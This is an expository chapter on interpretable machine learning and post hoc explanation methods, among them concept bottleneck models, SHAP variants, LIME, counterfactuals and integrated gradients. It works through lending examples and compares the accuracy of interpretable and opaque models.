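The models described so far need input columns that mean something to a person, and a single pixel of an X-ray doesn't. For such data, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea of splitting a neural network into two stages. The first stage turns the input into scores for named concepts, and the second predicts the outcome from those scores alone. In the paper's knee X-ray system, the first stage scores ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the second uses those scores to grade the severity of arthritis.

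Some models score features in an image, such as bone spurs, and then calculate a grade from those scores in a second stage. If a radiologist realises that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct its score and the second stage will recalculate the grade. They can also inspect how the second stage works if the developers keep it simple, but they can't see how the first stage got from the pixels to "bone spur".

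The training images need labels for every concept as well as for the outcome. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training on these labels. In independent training, each stage learns from the true labels. In sequential training, the first stage learns the concepts, and the second then learns from the first stage's predicted scores. In joint training, both stages learn together, and a setting determines how much concept accuracy counts. Joint training lets the concept scores shift towards whatever helps the final prediction.

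### Concept leakage

Concept scores can carry information that their names don't describe, a problem known as leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model classified digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but they had removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were always false, so the model should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time, even though its first stage had learned the concepts separately from the odd-or-even task.

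This happened because the first stage produced a probability instead of a yes or no. The predicted probability that a digit is a 4 varies slightly with the digit's shape, even when none of the digits are 4s, and the second stage learned to use those variations. A lender could have the same problem with a model that scores a "regular salary" concept from bank statements. If small differences in that score also reflected where the applicant shops, a notice citing irregular pay would be misleading.

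Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage for each concept as

(information the predicted score gives about the outcome − information the true label gives about it) / total uncertainty about the outcome,

and average the results over the concepts. Across eight datasets, the measure correlated with how models responded when someone corrected their concepts, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84.

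They also trace leakage to several design choices. Joint training may give too little weight to the concepts, or the scores may hold more detail than the labels. Leakage also increases when important concepts are missing. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no biopsy concept covers that, so training may encode clues about it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for the wrong reason. Finally, the second stage may be too simple for the task. A linear second stage is easy to read, but it can push hidden complexity into the concept scores.

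The most direct remedy is to train the stages independently and convert every concept score to a yes or no. Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in such "hard" models. Mahinpei and colleagues, however, found that even random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts reveal a lot about the data if there are enough of them. The findings are compatible because Parisini's measure subtracts whatever the true labels reveal, so it wouldn't count this as leakage. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) report that hard models leak less but often predict the outcome less well and are difficult to train. They add that a model can score highly on both concepts and outcomes while leaking information or basing a concept on the wrong part of the image.

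A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero because it predicted the outcome from the image, bypassing the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests concept use more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the images and retraining. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. The paper's own design passed, but a "label-free" model, which needs no human concept labels, leaked strongly.

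Some newer designs store a list of numbers for each concept but show the user only one score. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested such a model on bird photographs. Species predictions from the hidden numbers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those from the displayed scores, and 16.3 points more accurate in a harder version of the test.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful because real concept lists are rarely complete. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts available, a model with little leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A second model, which had 500 extra unnamed values alongside the concepts and was also trained to identify birds correctly when given the correct concepts, reached 73.3%. It recognised the concepts almost as well as the first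 model and still responded properly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga sees little reason to prefer the less accurate model when both offer at least a partial explanation.

That is persuasive for identifying birds but less so when an applicant has been refused, because the extra 26 percentage points came from values that nobody can name, and the real reason for the refusal could be among them. Parisini and colleagues advise developers to check first whether the true concept labels can predict the outcome. If they can't, and no more labels are available, the task isn't suited to this kind of model.

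### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains a decision by showing similar examples. Rudin describes one that Chen, Li and colleagues built to identify birds. During training, the network picks out parts of the training photographs that are typical of each species, such as a blue jay's head or feathers. Given a new photograph, it finds the parts most similar to these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. A user sees the matching parts and their weights, which the network used to decide.

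The network also learns its own measure of similarity. A user can see that it matched this bird's throat to a sparrow's throat, but not whether the match depended on colour, texture or lighting. Rudin adds that these networks are harder to train than ordinary ones.

### What readability depends on

Size is the easiest condition to check. Rudin cites a rule of thumb from psychology that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. Babbar and colleagues cite research in which people found decision trees with fewer leaves easier to interpret, but preferred deeper trees when the number of leaves was the same.

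A large model can still give short explanations. Rudin imagines a lender that refuses a loan if the applicant meets any one of hundreds of conditions, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of accounts in arrears. The applicant needs to see only the condition that applied, though an auditor would have to read all of them.

The features must also make sense to the person reading the explanation. An additive model can produce a neat curve for the logarithm of a spending ratio, but the applicant will understand that curve no better than the coefficient in the 400-feature regression.

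Readers also need to understand how an application is turned into model inputs. SPLIT accepts only yes-or-no features, so a separate step must first cut income into bands. Babbar and colleagues chose the cut-off points with a method that relies on a larger collection of trees. A reader might see a cut at $41,500 in the final tree but could not tell from that tree why it was there. Missing values can also mislead readers. If the pipeline replaces them with zeros and adds a flag, as in the Lending Club experiment, an additive model splits the effect of an unknown income between the income curve at zero and the flag. An analyst who read only the curve would give the applicant the wrong figure.

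Even a fully readable model can be unstable. Rudin acknowledges that a small change in the training data may produce a completely different tree with the same accuracy, and considers this an advantage because experts can choose the tree that makes most sense. It is more of a problem for a lender that retrains every month, because two equally readable models could refuse the same applicant for different reasons.

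## How post hoc explanations are computed

A lender that uses an XGBoost model has no scorecard or curves to read, so it needs a second computation to find out why the model refused an applicant. The most common kind, feature attribution, compares the applicant's score with that of a reference, such as a typical borrower, and divides the difference among the features. Counterfactual methods search for a change to the application that would have reversed the decision.

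### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. To explain a model, analysts treat the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings. Feature i then receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The terms are:

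- **d** is the number of features, and **|S|** is the number in the set S, which is called a coalition.
- **v(S)** is the model's output when only the features in S take the applicant's values. Most models need a value for every feature, so the others must come from somewhere else.
- **v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)** is the change in the output when feature i joins the coalition.
- **|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!** is a weight. If someone revealed the applicant's features one at a time in random order, it would be the probability that exactly the features in S came before i. (The exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1.)

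A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change it makes, taken over every possible order.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the four conditions that only Shapley values satisfy together. The contributions add up to the total, features with interchangeable effects get equal credit, a feature that never changes the output gets none, and the contributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the separate contributions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several existing explanation methods share one additive form and proposed Shapley values, under the name SHAP, as the standard for all of them.

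The equal split also matches intuition in at least one simple case. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, told 34 people that having both a fever and a cough raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split. However, the participants were given the starting risk of 20, whereas an analyst explaining a loan decision has to choose the starting point.

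### One applicant, two references

Suppose a model flags a loan (output 1) if the applicant has both high debt and a short credit history, and otherwise outputs 0. The applicant in this example has both. The table shows the model's output for each coalition of features when the missing values come from one of two reference people.

| Values taken from the applicant | Reference has low debt, long history | Reference has high debt, long history |
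|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Debt only | 0 | 0 |
| History only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, each weight in the formula is ½. Against the reference with low debt, the values are

debt = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5

history = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5.

Against the reference with high debt, they are

debt = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

history = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1.

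For the same model and applicant, a notice based on the low-debt reference would give two reasons for the flag, and a notice based on the high-debt reference would give one. The second notice would leave out debt because debt can't explain why the model treated the applicant differently from someone with equally high debt. Sarpong and Commey make this point with an equivalent model, and conclude that each answer is valid relative to its own reference.

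Analysts usually compare an applicant with many people, called the background data. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that the result is the average of the explanations from comparing the applicant with each person individually. If 80 of 100 background borrowers had low debt and a long history, and 20 had high debt and a long history, debt would get 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4 and history would get 0.6. Changing the proportions of these two groups would change both numbers.

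Merrick and Taly recommend reading an attribution as a comparison with a particular group. A lender could compare a refused applicant with all applicants or only with those it approved. The second comparison seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, but the lender has to choose it deliberately.

### KernelSHAP

The exact formula soon requires too much computation as the number of features grows. A model with 20 features has about a million coalitions, and one with the 150 Lending Club features would have about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵. Programs therefore have to approximate the result. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms, which differ in how they remove a feature and how they estimate the result.

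KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model that returns an output for a given input. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random set of coalitions.
2. For each coalition, keep the applicant's values for the features in it and fill in the rest from each row of the background data.
3. Run the model on these mixed applications and average the outputs to get v(S).
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features were in the coalition. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

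The regression gives a coalition S the weight

(d − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of the same size) × |S| × (d − |S|) ].

With four features, a coalition of one or three gets a weight of 0.25, and a coalition of two gets 0.125. The nearly empty and nearly full coalitions count most because they come closest to showing a feature's effect alone, or its effect when everything else is known. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so in practice the regression must match them exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression on all the coalitions gives the exact Shapley values.

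Estimates based on a sample of coalitions vary from run to run. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) explained one prediction about a person's income 250 times and found that nearly all the error came from this random variation rather than bias. The variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many. Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the set of features it left out, made the estimates converge faster. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes reducing the computation in a different way, by never drawing the same coalition twice.

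The documentation for SHAP, the software library named after the method, gives a default of 2,048 samples plus two for each feature. That is enough to cover every coalition for a model with up to 11 features. A model with 150 features gets 2,348 samples, a tiny fraction of its possible coalitions. An analyst can set a random seed to get the same numbers each time, but this doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

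Defaults can also change between versions. Since version 0.47, the library's KernelSHAP program has included only the top ten features in an explanation by default. Earlier versions used a statistical rule to choose the number of features or kept them all. An analyst who reran an old script after an upgrade could get a shorter list of features from the same model. Programs can also have errors. ModelOriented, which publishes an R package for KernelSHAP, reports fixing a bug in the package's calculation of the regression weights.

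Background data can change with the batch being explained, which is easy to miss. MLflow's function for computing and logging KernelSHAP explanations, for example, builds the background data by condensing the applications being explained into at most 100 rows. An applicant whose refusal was explained in a batch of refusals would therefore be compared with other refused applicants, and could get different reasons in a batch that also included approvals.

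### Correlated features

KernelSHAP replaces the features it leaves out with values from a background dataset, even if those values don't fit the features it keeps. For example, it might give a 20-year-old applicant another borrower's 30-year credit history. The model will return a score for this impossible combination, but its training data provides no basis for judging whether the score is sensible.

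The interventional method fills in an applicant's missing feature values by averaging over everyone in the background data. The conditional method averages only over people who resemble the applicant on the known features, so a 20-year-old would get a credit history typical of 20-year-olds. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, but KernelSHAP computes the interventional version by assuming that the features are independent. The two versions agree only if that assumption is true.

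Merrick and Taly show how much the choice between interventional and conditional methods can matter, using a model that recommends men to a removals firm and ignores everything else. In their data, 90% of applicants are men and half are good at lifting, but all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the model's output is 1, compared with an average of 0.9. The interventional method attributes the whole difference of 0.1 to sex. The conditional method attributes 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting, because knowing that an applicant lifts well reveals that he is a man. Someone reading the conditional explanation would think the model used lifting ability.

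Researchers disagree about which version to use. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version in almost all cases because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one tests the model on implausible people and can exaggerate the importance of highly correlated features. For a credit notice that must give the model's actual reasons, the interventional version seems safer because it never attributes influence to a feature the model doesn't use. A lender using it should still check how many of the mixed applications are realistic.

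### TreeSHAP

For models made of decision trees, such as XGBoost and random forests, Lundberg, Erion and Lee's TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate Shapley values without sampling coalitions.

At each split in a tree, the calculation follows the applicant's branch if the coalition includes the feature used there. Otherwise, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. Repeating this for every coalition would be slow, so TreeSHAP goes through each tree once, tracking the proportion of coalitions of each size that would reach each branch. It then adds up the results for all the trees, which is valid because the model's output is also a sum over trees.

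With TreeSHAP, the work is proportional to T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2ᵈ, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree, D the greatest depth, and d the number of features. Lundberg, Erion and Lee explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimates that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for its kidney-disease data alone. It also stresses that TreeSHAP's results don't vary between runs.

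The version just described is called path-dependent, and it needs no separate background data because the trees already store the training counts. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how the trees happen to be arranged. Suppose the model that flags high debt with a short history was trained on 100 people:

| | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| **High debt** | 10 | 30 |
| **Low debt** | 30 | 30 |

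Two trees can make identical predictions for everyone even though one splits on debt first and the other on history first. In the tree that splits on debt first, if the coalition contains only debt, the calculation follows the high-debt branch, where 10 of the 40 people have a short history, so v = 0.25. If the coalition contains only history, 40 of the 100 people go down the high-debt branch, where the applicant's short history leads to a flag, so v = 0.4. With no features known, v = 0.1. The Shapley formula then gives debt 0.375 and history 0.525. If the tree splits on history first, these two values swap.

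| Calculation | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, debt checked first | 0.375 | 0.525 |
| Path-dependent, history checked first | 0.525 | 0.375 |
| Interventional, with all 100 people as background data | 0.45 | 0.45 |

An exact conditional calculation would also give each feature 0.45, so the path-dependent version doesn't match either definition here. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to an implicit assumption that the feature at a split is independent of the others. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) found in a simulation that path-dependent TreeSHAP did not match the model's interventional SHAP values when two features had a correlation of only 0.3.

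TreeSHAP also has an interventional version that uses background data. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out that its results depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, so two differently arranged trees that make the same predictions get the same explanation. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that the method is fast because, on any path through a tree, it needs to consider only the features that send the row being explained and the background row in different directions. It repeats this calculation for each background row, and the SHAP documentation suggests using between 100 and 1,000 rows.

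An analyst can switch between the versions by accident. In current releases of SHAP, TreeSHAP is interventional if the analyst supplies background data and path-dependent otherwise. The shapiq library uses the path-dependent version by default. SHAP also explains an XGBoost classifier in log-odds unless the analyst selects probabilities, which it supports only in the interventional version. A faster "approximate" option considers only one order of features and, according to the documentation, gives too much weight to splits low in the tree. When TreeSHAP is called exact, this means only that it has no sampling error once these choices are fixed.

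### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

Here f is the opaque model and each z is a variation on the application. The squared term measures how far g's prediction is from f's, and π(z) gives more weight to variations closer to the original application. The penalty Ω(g) keeps g simple, for example by limiting it to five features. When g is linear, its coefficients are the explanation.

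LIME generates variations of the input at random. To explain a decision about a document, for example, it removes random words and runs the opaque model on what is left. Different variations can produce different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise because variations far from the original input get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. An analyst can check how much the coefficients vary by running LIME several times with different seeds.

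The width of the neighbourhood enters through the weight

π(z) = exp(−distance² / σ²),

where σ is the width. A variation at a distance of 1 gets a weight of 0.78 if σ is 2, but only 0.02 if σ is 0.5. This can change the explanation completely. Suppose predicted risk jumps from 20% to 80% when the debt-to-income ratio reaches 0.5, and is flat on either side. For an applicant with a ratio of 0.6, a narrow neighbourhood would contain almost nothing but 80% predictions, so LIME would report that debt had no effect. A wide neighbourhood would take in the jump and make debt look important. A fixed seed doesn't help with this problem, because both answers would come out the same every time.

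A straight line may also fit the model badly even near the applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the line matches the model's predictions for the variations, which would at least warn the reader of a poor fit.

LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a weighted regression, but with different weights. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual choices don't produce Shapley values, so its contributions may not add up to the score being explained. They also class LIME among the methods that assume independent features, so, like KernelSHAP, it can test the model on unrealistic applicants.

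### Counterfactual explanations

The applicant in the two-feature example has two counterfactuals, lower debt or a longer history, since either would remove the flag.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the smallest change that gives the desired result. They keep the model fixed and adjust the application x′ to minimise

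λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired score, x is the real application, and d measures the distance between the two applications. The program increases λ, the penalty for missing the desired score, until the result is close enough. It starts from several random points because a search can get stuck at a change that only looks smallest compared with similar ones. The program keeps the best result, though a lender could offer several of them as alternatives.

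Which change is smallest depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results. They measure this variation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the middle value. If the deviation is £10,000 for income and one for missed payments, a £15,000 rise in income counts as 1.5 and one fewer missed payment counts as 1. If either change were enough, the program would choose one fewer missed payment.

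Wachter and colleagues used a neural network that predicted law students' grades to show how the distance measure affects the result. One student had a previous grade average of 3.1 and an entrance-exam score of 39, and the program looked for a change that would bring the predicted grade to the overall average. With an unscaled distance, it lowered the previous grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. After scaling each feature, it lowered the grade average only to 3.0 and the exam score to 34. The unscaled search also produced impossible answers, including a negative grade average for another student and fractional values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues fixed the race values by trying 0 and 1 separately and keeping the closer result.

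The smallest change may not help the applicant. Nobody can go back and open their first account ten years earlier, so a lender might restrict the search to features that people can change, such as debt. The basic definition also holds every other feature constant, although a higher income may require a new job, which would shorten the applicant's time with their employer. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing such features together.

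A counterfactual also leaves out most of what affected the decision. If a counterfactual doesn't change a person's race, for example, that isn't evidence that the model ignored race.

### Gradient-based attribution

A faster method for neural networks is to calculate the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each input changes slightly. This takes a single backward pass through the network. The method doesn't work for ordinary decision trees, because their outputs stay constant between sudden jumps. A neural network's output can also be nearly flat in some regions, where the plain gradient may be close to zero even for a feature that had a large effect on the score.

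Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference x′ to the applicant x:

contributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for feature i along the line.

In a smooth version of the two-feature model, debt and history each run from 0 to 1 and the output is their product. The gradient for debt equals the value of history, which averages 0.5 on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so debt gets 0.5 and, by symmetry, so does history. If the path starts from (1, 0) instead, debt never changes and gets 0, while history gets 1. The Shapley formula gave the same results for these two references, so a lender that switched to this method would still have to choose one.

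Sarpong and Commey report that programs typically approximate the average with 20 to 300 steps. The results are repeatable when the reference and number of steps are fixed, but some related methods add randomness. GradientSHAP draws random references from the data, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

### Access, settings and repeatability

The last column of the table applies when the model, application, software version and all listed settings stay the same.

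| Method | What it needs | Settings that change the answer | Do repeated runs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KernelSHAP** | Model outputs and background data | Background data, number of samples, limit on the number of features, output scale | Only with a fixed seed, or if it uses every coalition |
| **TreeSHAP, interventional** | The trees and background data | Background data, output scale, "approximate" option | Yes |
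| **TreeSHAP, path-dependent** | The trees and their stored training counts | "Approximate" option | Yes, but a differently arranged model with the same predictions may give another answer |
| **LIME** | Model outputs and a way to generate variations | Neighbourhood width, distance measure, number of variations, limit on the number of features | Only with a fixed seed |
| **Counterfactual search** | Model outputs, and usually gradients for the method of Wachter and colleagues | Desired score, distance measure, features allowed to change, number of starting points | Only with fixed starting points |
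| **Integrated gradients** | The model's gradients and a reference | Reference, path, number of steps | Yes |

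## Whether high-stakes decisions need an interpretable model

A lender that fixes every setting of its explainer will get the same explanation each time, but the explanation may still be wrong. Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should avoid this risk where they can by using models that need no separate explanation. The argument comes down to four steps:

1. A post hoc explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere. If it did, it would be the model, and nobody would need the opaque one.
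2. People can't tell in which cases the explanation is wrong.
3. For many high-stakes problems, an interpretable model is about as accurate as an opaque one.
4. Developers should therefore try to build an interpretable model first.

Rudin accepts that some high-stakes problems might require an opaque model, but reports that she has never encountered such a problem in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

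### Incomplete explanations and false ones

The first step applies to explanations that are themselves models, such as a simple rule trained to copy an opaque model's predictions. If the copy agrees with the original for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the original's predictions for the other 10%. Even a copy that always agrees can give the wrong reasons for those predictions. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and in these data age and criminal history are correlated with race. Race could therefore have helped to predict the scores because the linear model missed nonlinear effects of age and criminal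 history, even if COMPAS never used race.

Many post hoc explanations don't try to copy the model, though. A lender might use a counterfactual to tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had owed $1,000 less. The lender can run the model on the changed application, and if the model approves it, the statement is true, even though it leaves out everything else about the model. Interventional TreeSHAP also gives an exact answer to a limited question: how the applicant's score compares with those of the background borrowers.

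Rudin replies that an explanation can leave out so much that it is useless. Heatmaps that show which parts of an image a classifier used can be almost identical for two different answers. In one example, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks much like the heatmap for "flute" on the same photograph. Rudin would rename most such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Those names suit a rule trained to copy a model, but they understate the value of a counterfactual that the lender has checked. The first step establishes that any explanation shorter than the model omits something, which may be something the applicant needed, but it does not establish that all explanations are wrong.

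### When explainers disagree

You can't tell from a 90% agreement rate which applicants are in the other 10%. Analysts often check for problems by running several explainers on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another.

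The team then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets, using enough samples for the results to settle. One test used a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those features were negatively correlated for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and more still on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

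Two explainers can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default for each missed payment, and 2 for each unit of debt-to-income ratio. An applicant has three missed payments and a ratio of 0.4. The plain gradient ranks the debt ratio first because its coefficient is larger. Gradient × Input multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's value, so it ranks missed payments first (1.5 against 0.8). The gradient measures how fast the score would change with each feature, while Gradient × Input measures how much each feature added to the score. The results from Krishna and colleagues fit this explanation. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, and Gradient × Input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

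An analyst who knows what each method is designed to explain can therefore accept some disagreement between them. The study team showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, but few seemed to choose on that basis. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Relying on intuition is more worrying, because an analyst who always picks the expected explanation will never discover that a model is doing something unexpected.

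Krishna and colleagues report how 14 people who had met the problem at work settled disagreements between explanations. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two tried to measure faithfulness, so 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule or no method at all. The sample is small, but the result supports the second step of the argument. The paper also cites research showing that a dishonest developer can make an explainer misreport a model, for instance to hide racial bias.

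### Why an attribution can't say what to change

A refused applicant may want to know whether paying off some debt would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP values can't answer this question in general. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score for the background data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate curves, each feature gets the attribution that its own curve would get alone.

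Suppose an analyst uses the attribution for debt to judge whether predicted risk rises or falls as the applicant's debt rises slightly. Call the chance of recognising a falling model the sensitivity and the chance of recognising a rising one the specificity, each for the worst case among all possible models. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

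If a model uses only debt, an attribution that satisfies completeness doesn't show how a small change in debt would affect the applicant's risk. Completeness forces the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose two such models both give the applicant a 60% risk and the background borrowers an average of 40%. The attribution to debt is then 20 percentage points in both. Yet paying off a little debt could lower the risk in one model and raise it in the other, as long as the models' differences elsewhere cancel out in the average.

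The theorem assumes that the model could take almost any shape, as a neural network can. It doesn't apply to a linear model, whose slope is the same everywhere. A monotonicity constraint on debt would also help by ruling out the second model in the example.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether real models are easier to explain than the worst case. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including credit approvals, and three image datasets. They then used explanation methods to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guesswork in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because those networks were fairly simple, but no method clearly beat guesswork on images.

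None of this means that SHAP miscalculates. It compares an applicant with a reference group, and a refusal notice could reasonably draw on that comparison. Advice about paying off debt needs a different calculation, and the most direct one is to change the debt and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many tries this takes. If a model's output can change by at most L for each unit of a feature, then n random tries within a distance δ will miss a change of size ε with a probability of at most

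(1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the chance of missing the change in n tries is at most 0.6ⁿ, so five tries would detect it at least 92% of the time. Varying ten features at once takes about 20,000 tries to reach a similar detection rate.

An XGBoost model doesn't meet the condition on L because its output jumps, but there is a simpler method for a single feature. If everything else about the applicant stays fixed, the score can change only at the debt levels where the trees split. An analyst can therefore get the complete, exact curve of score against debt for that applicant by scoring the application once between each pair of neighbouring splits, although the model itself is still opaque.

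In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe further limits of post hoc explanation when features are strongly correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. One training run may rely mainly on income and the next mainly on the ratio, with little difference in accuracy. They give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features by importance can match every such model, stay the same after retraining and put all the features in order. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models reduced ranking reversals to below 1%, but the average reports interchangeable features as tied and no longer describes the one model that refused the applicant.

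This result gives an interpretable model no advantage. The imbalance that Caraker and colleagues calculate is most extreme for Lasso, a kind of linear regression that drops some features and may keep only one of two that are correlated. Rudin also accepts that correlated features can make linear models unstable.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects cases in which SHAP scores mislead, in both classification and regression, and argues that researchers should reassess published conclusions that rely on SHAP. That seems justified where a study used SHAP to determine what a model would do with different inputs. But a lender can't tell from these cases how often SHAP will mislead it about its own model.

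### Accuracy on tabular data

Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and notes that a well-known chart of it from DARPA, the US defence research agency, was not based on data. This matters because a lender might accept imperfect explanations in exchange for better decisions if interpretable models were much less accurate.

The evidence that interpretable models can match opaque ones varies in strength. The three-rule CORELS list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this doesn't show that the list would match the best machine-learning model. Rudin adds that COMPAS might well count as interpretable if its owner published it, so the case is more an argument against secrecy than against complexity. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. The organisers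 asked for an opaque model with an explanation, but Rudin's team won a prize with an interpretable additive model. Interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on the FICO data.

A project to predict electrical failures under New York's streets suggests that comparing models on a fixed dataset may undervalue readable ones. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on such a dataset. The team made larger gains when it could understand the results, find mistakes in the data and train again.

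Recent benchmarks mostly support the claim for tabular data. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) compared tuned models on 24 real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, from areas including credit risk, health and marketing. The paper's own method, IAIML-R, combines short patterns in a sparse logistic regression.

| Model | Mean AUC | Average number of parts |
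|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.9094 | 3,051 leaves |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.9080 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.9079 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit (rules and linear terms) | 0.9003 | 133 terms |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 140 patterns and features |

The gap between LightGBM and the explainable boosting machine is 0.0014. If these were loan models, then out of 10,000 pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower, the explainable boosting machine would put about 14 more in the wrong order. Few lenders could justify giving up readability for that. However, the explainable boosting machine has over 2,000 table cells. A reader sees them as points on curves and maps, which are easier to read than thousands of leaves but much harder than a scorecard. The more compact models would put about 90 more pairs per 10,000 in the wrong order than LightGBM.

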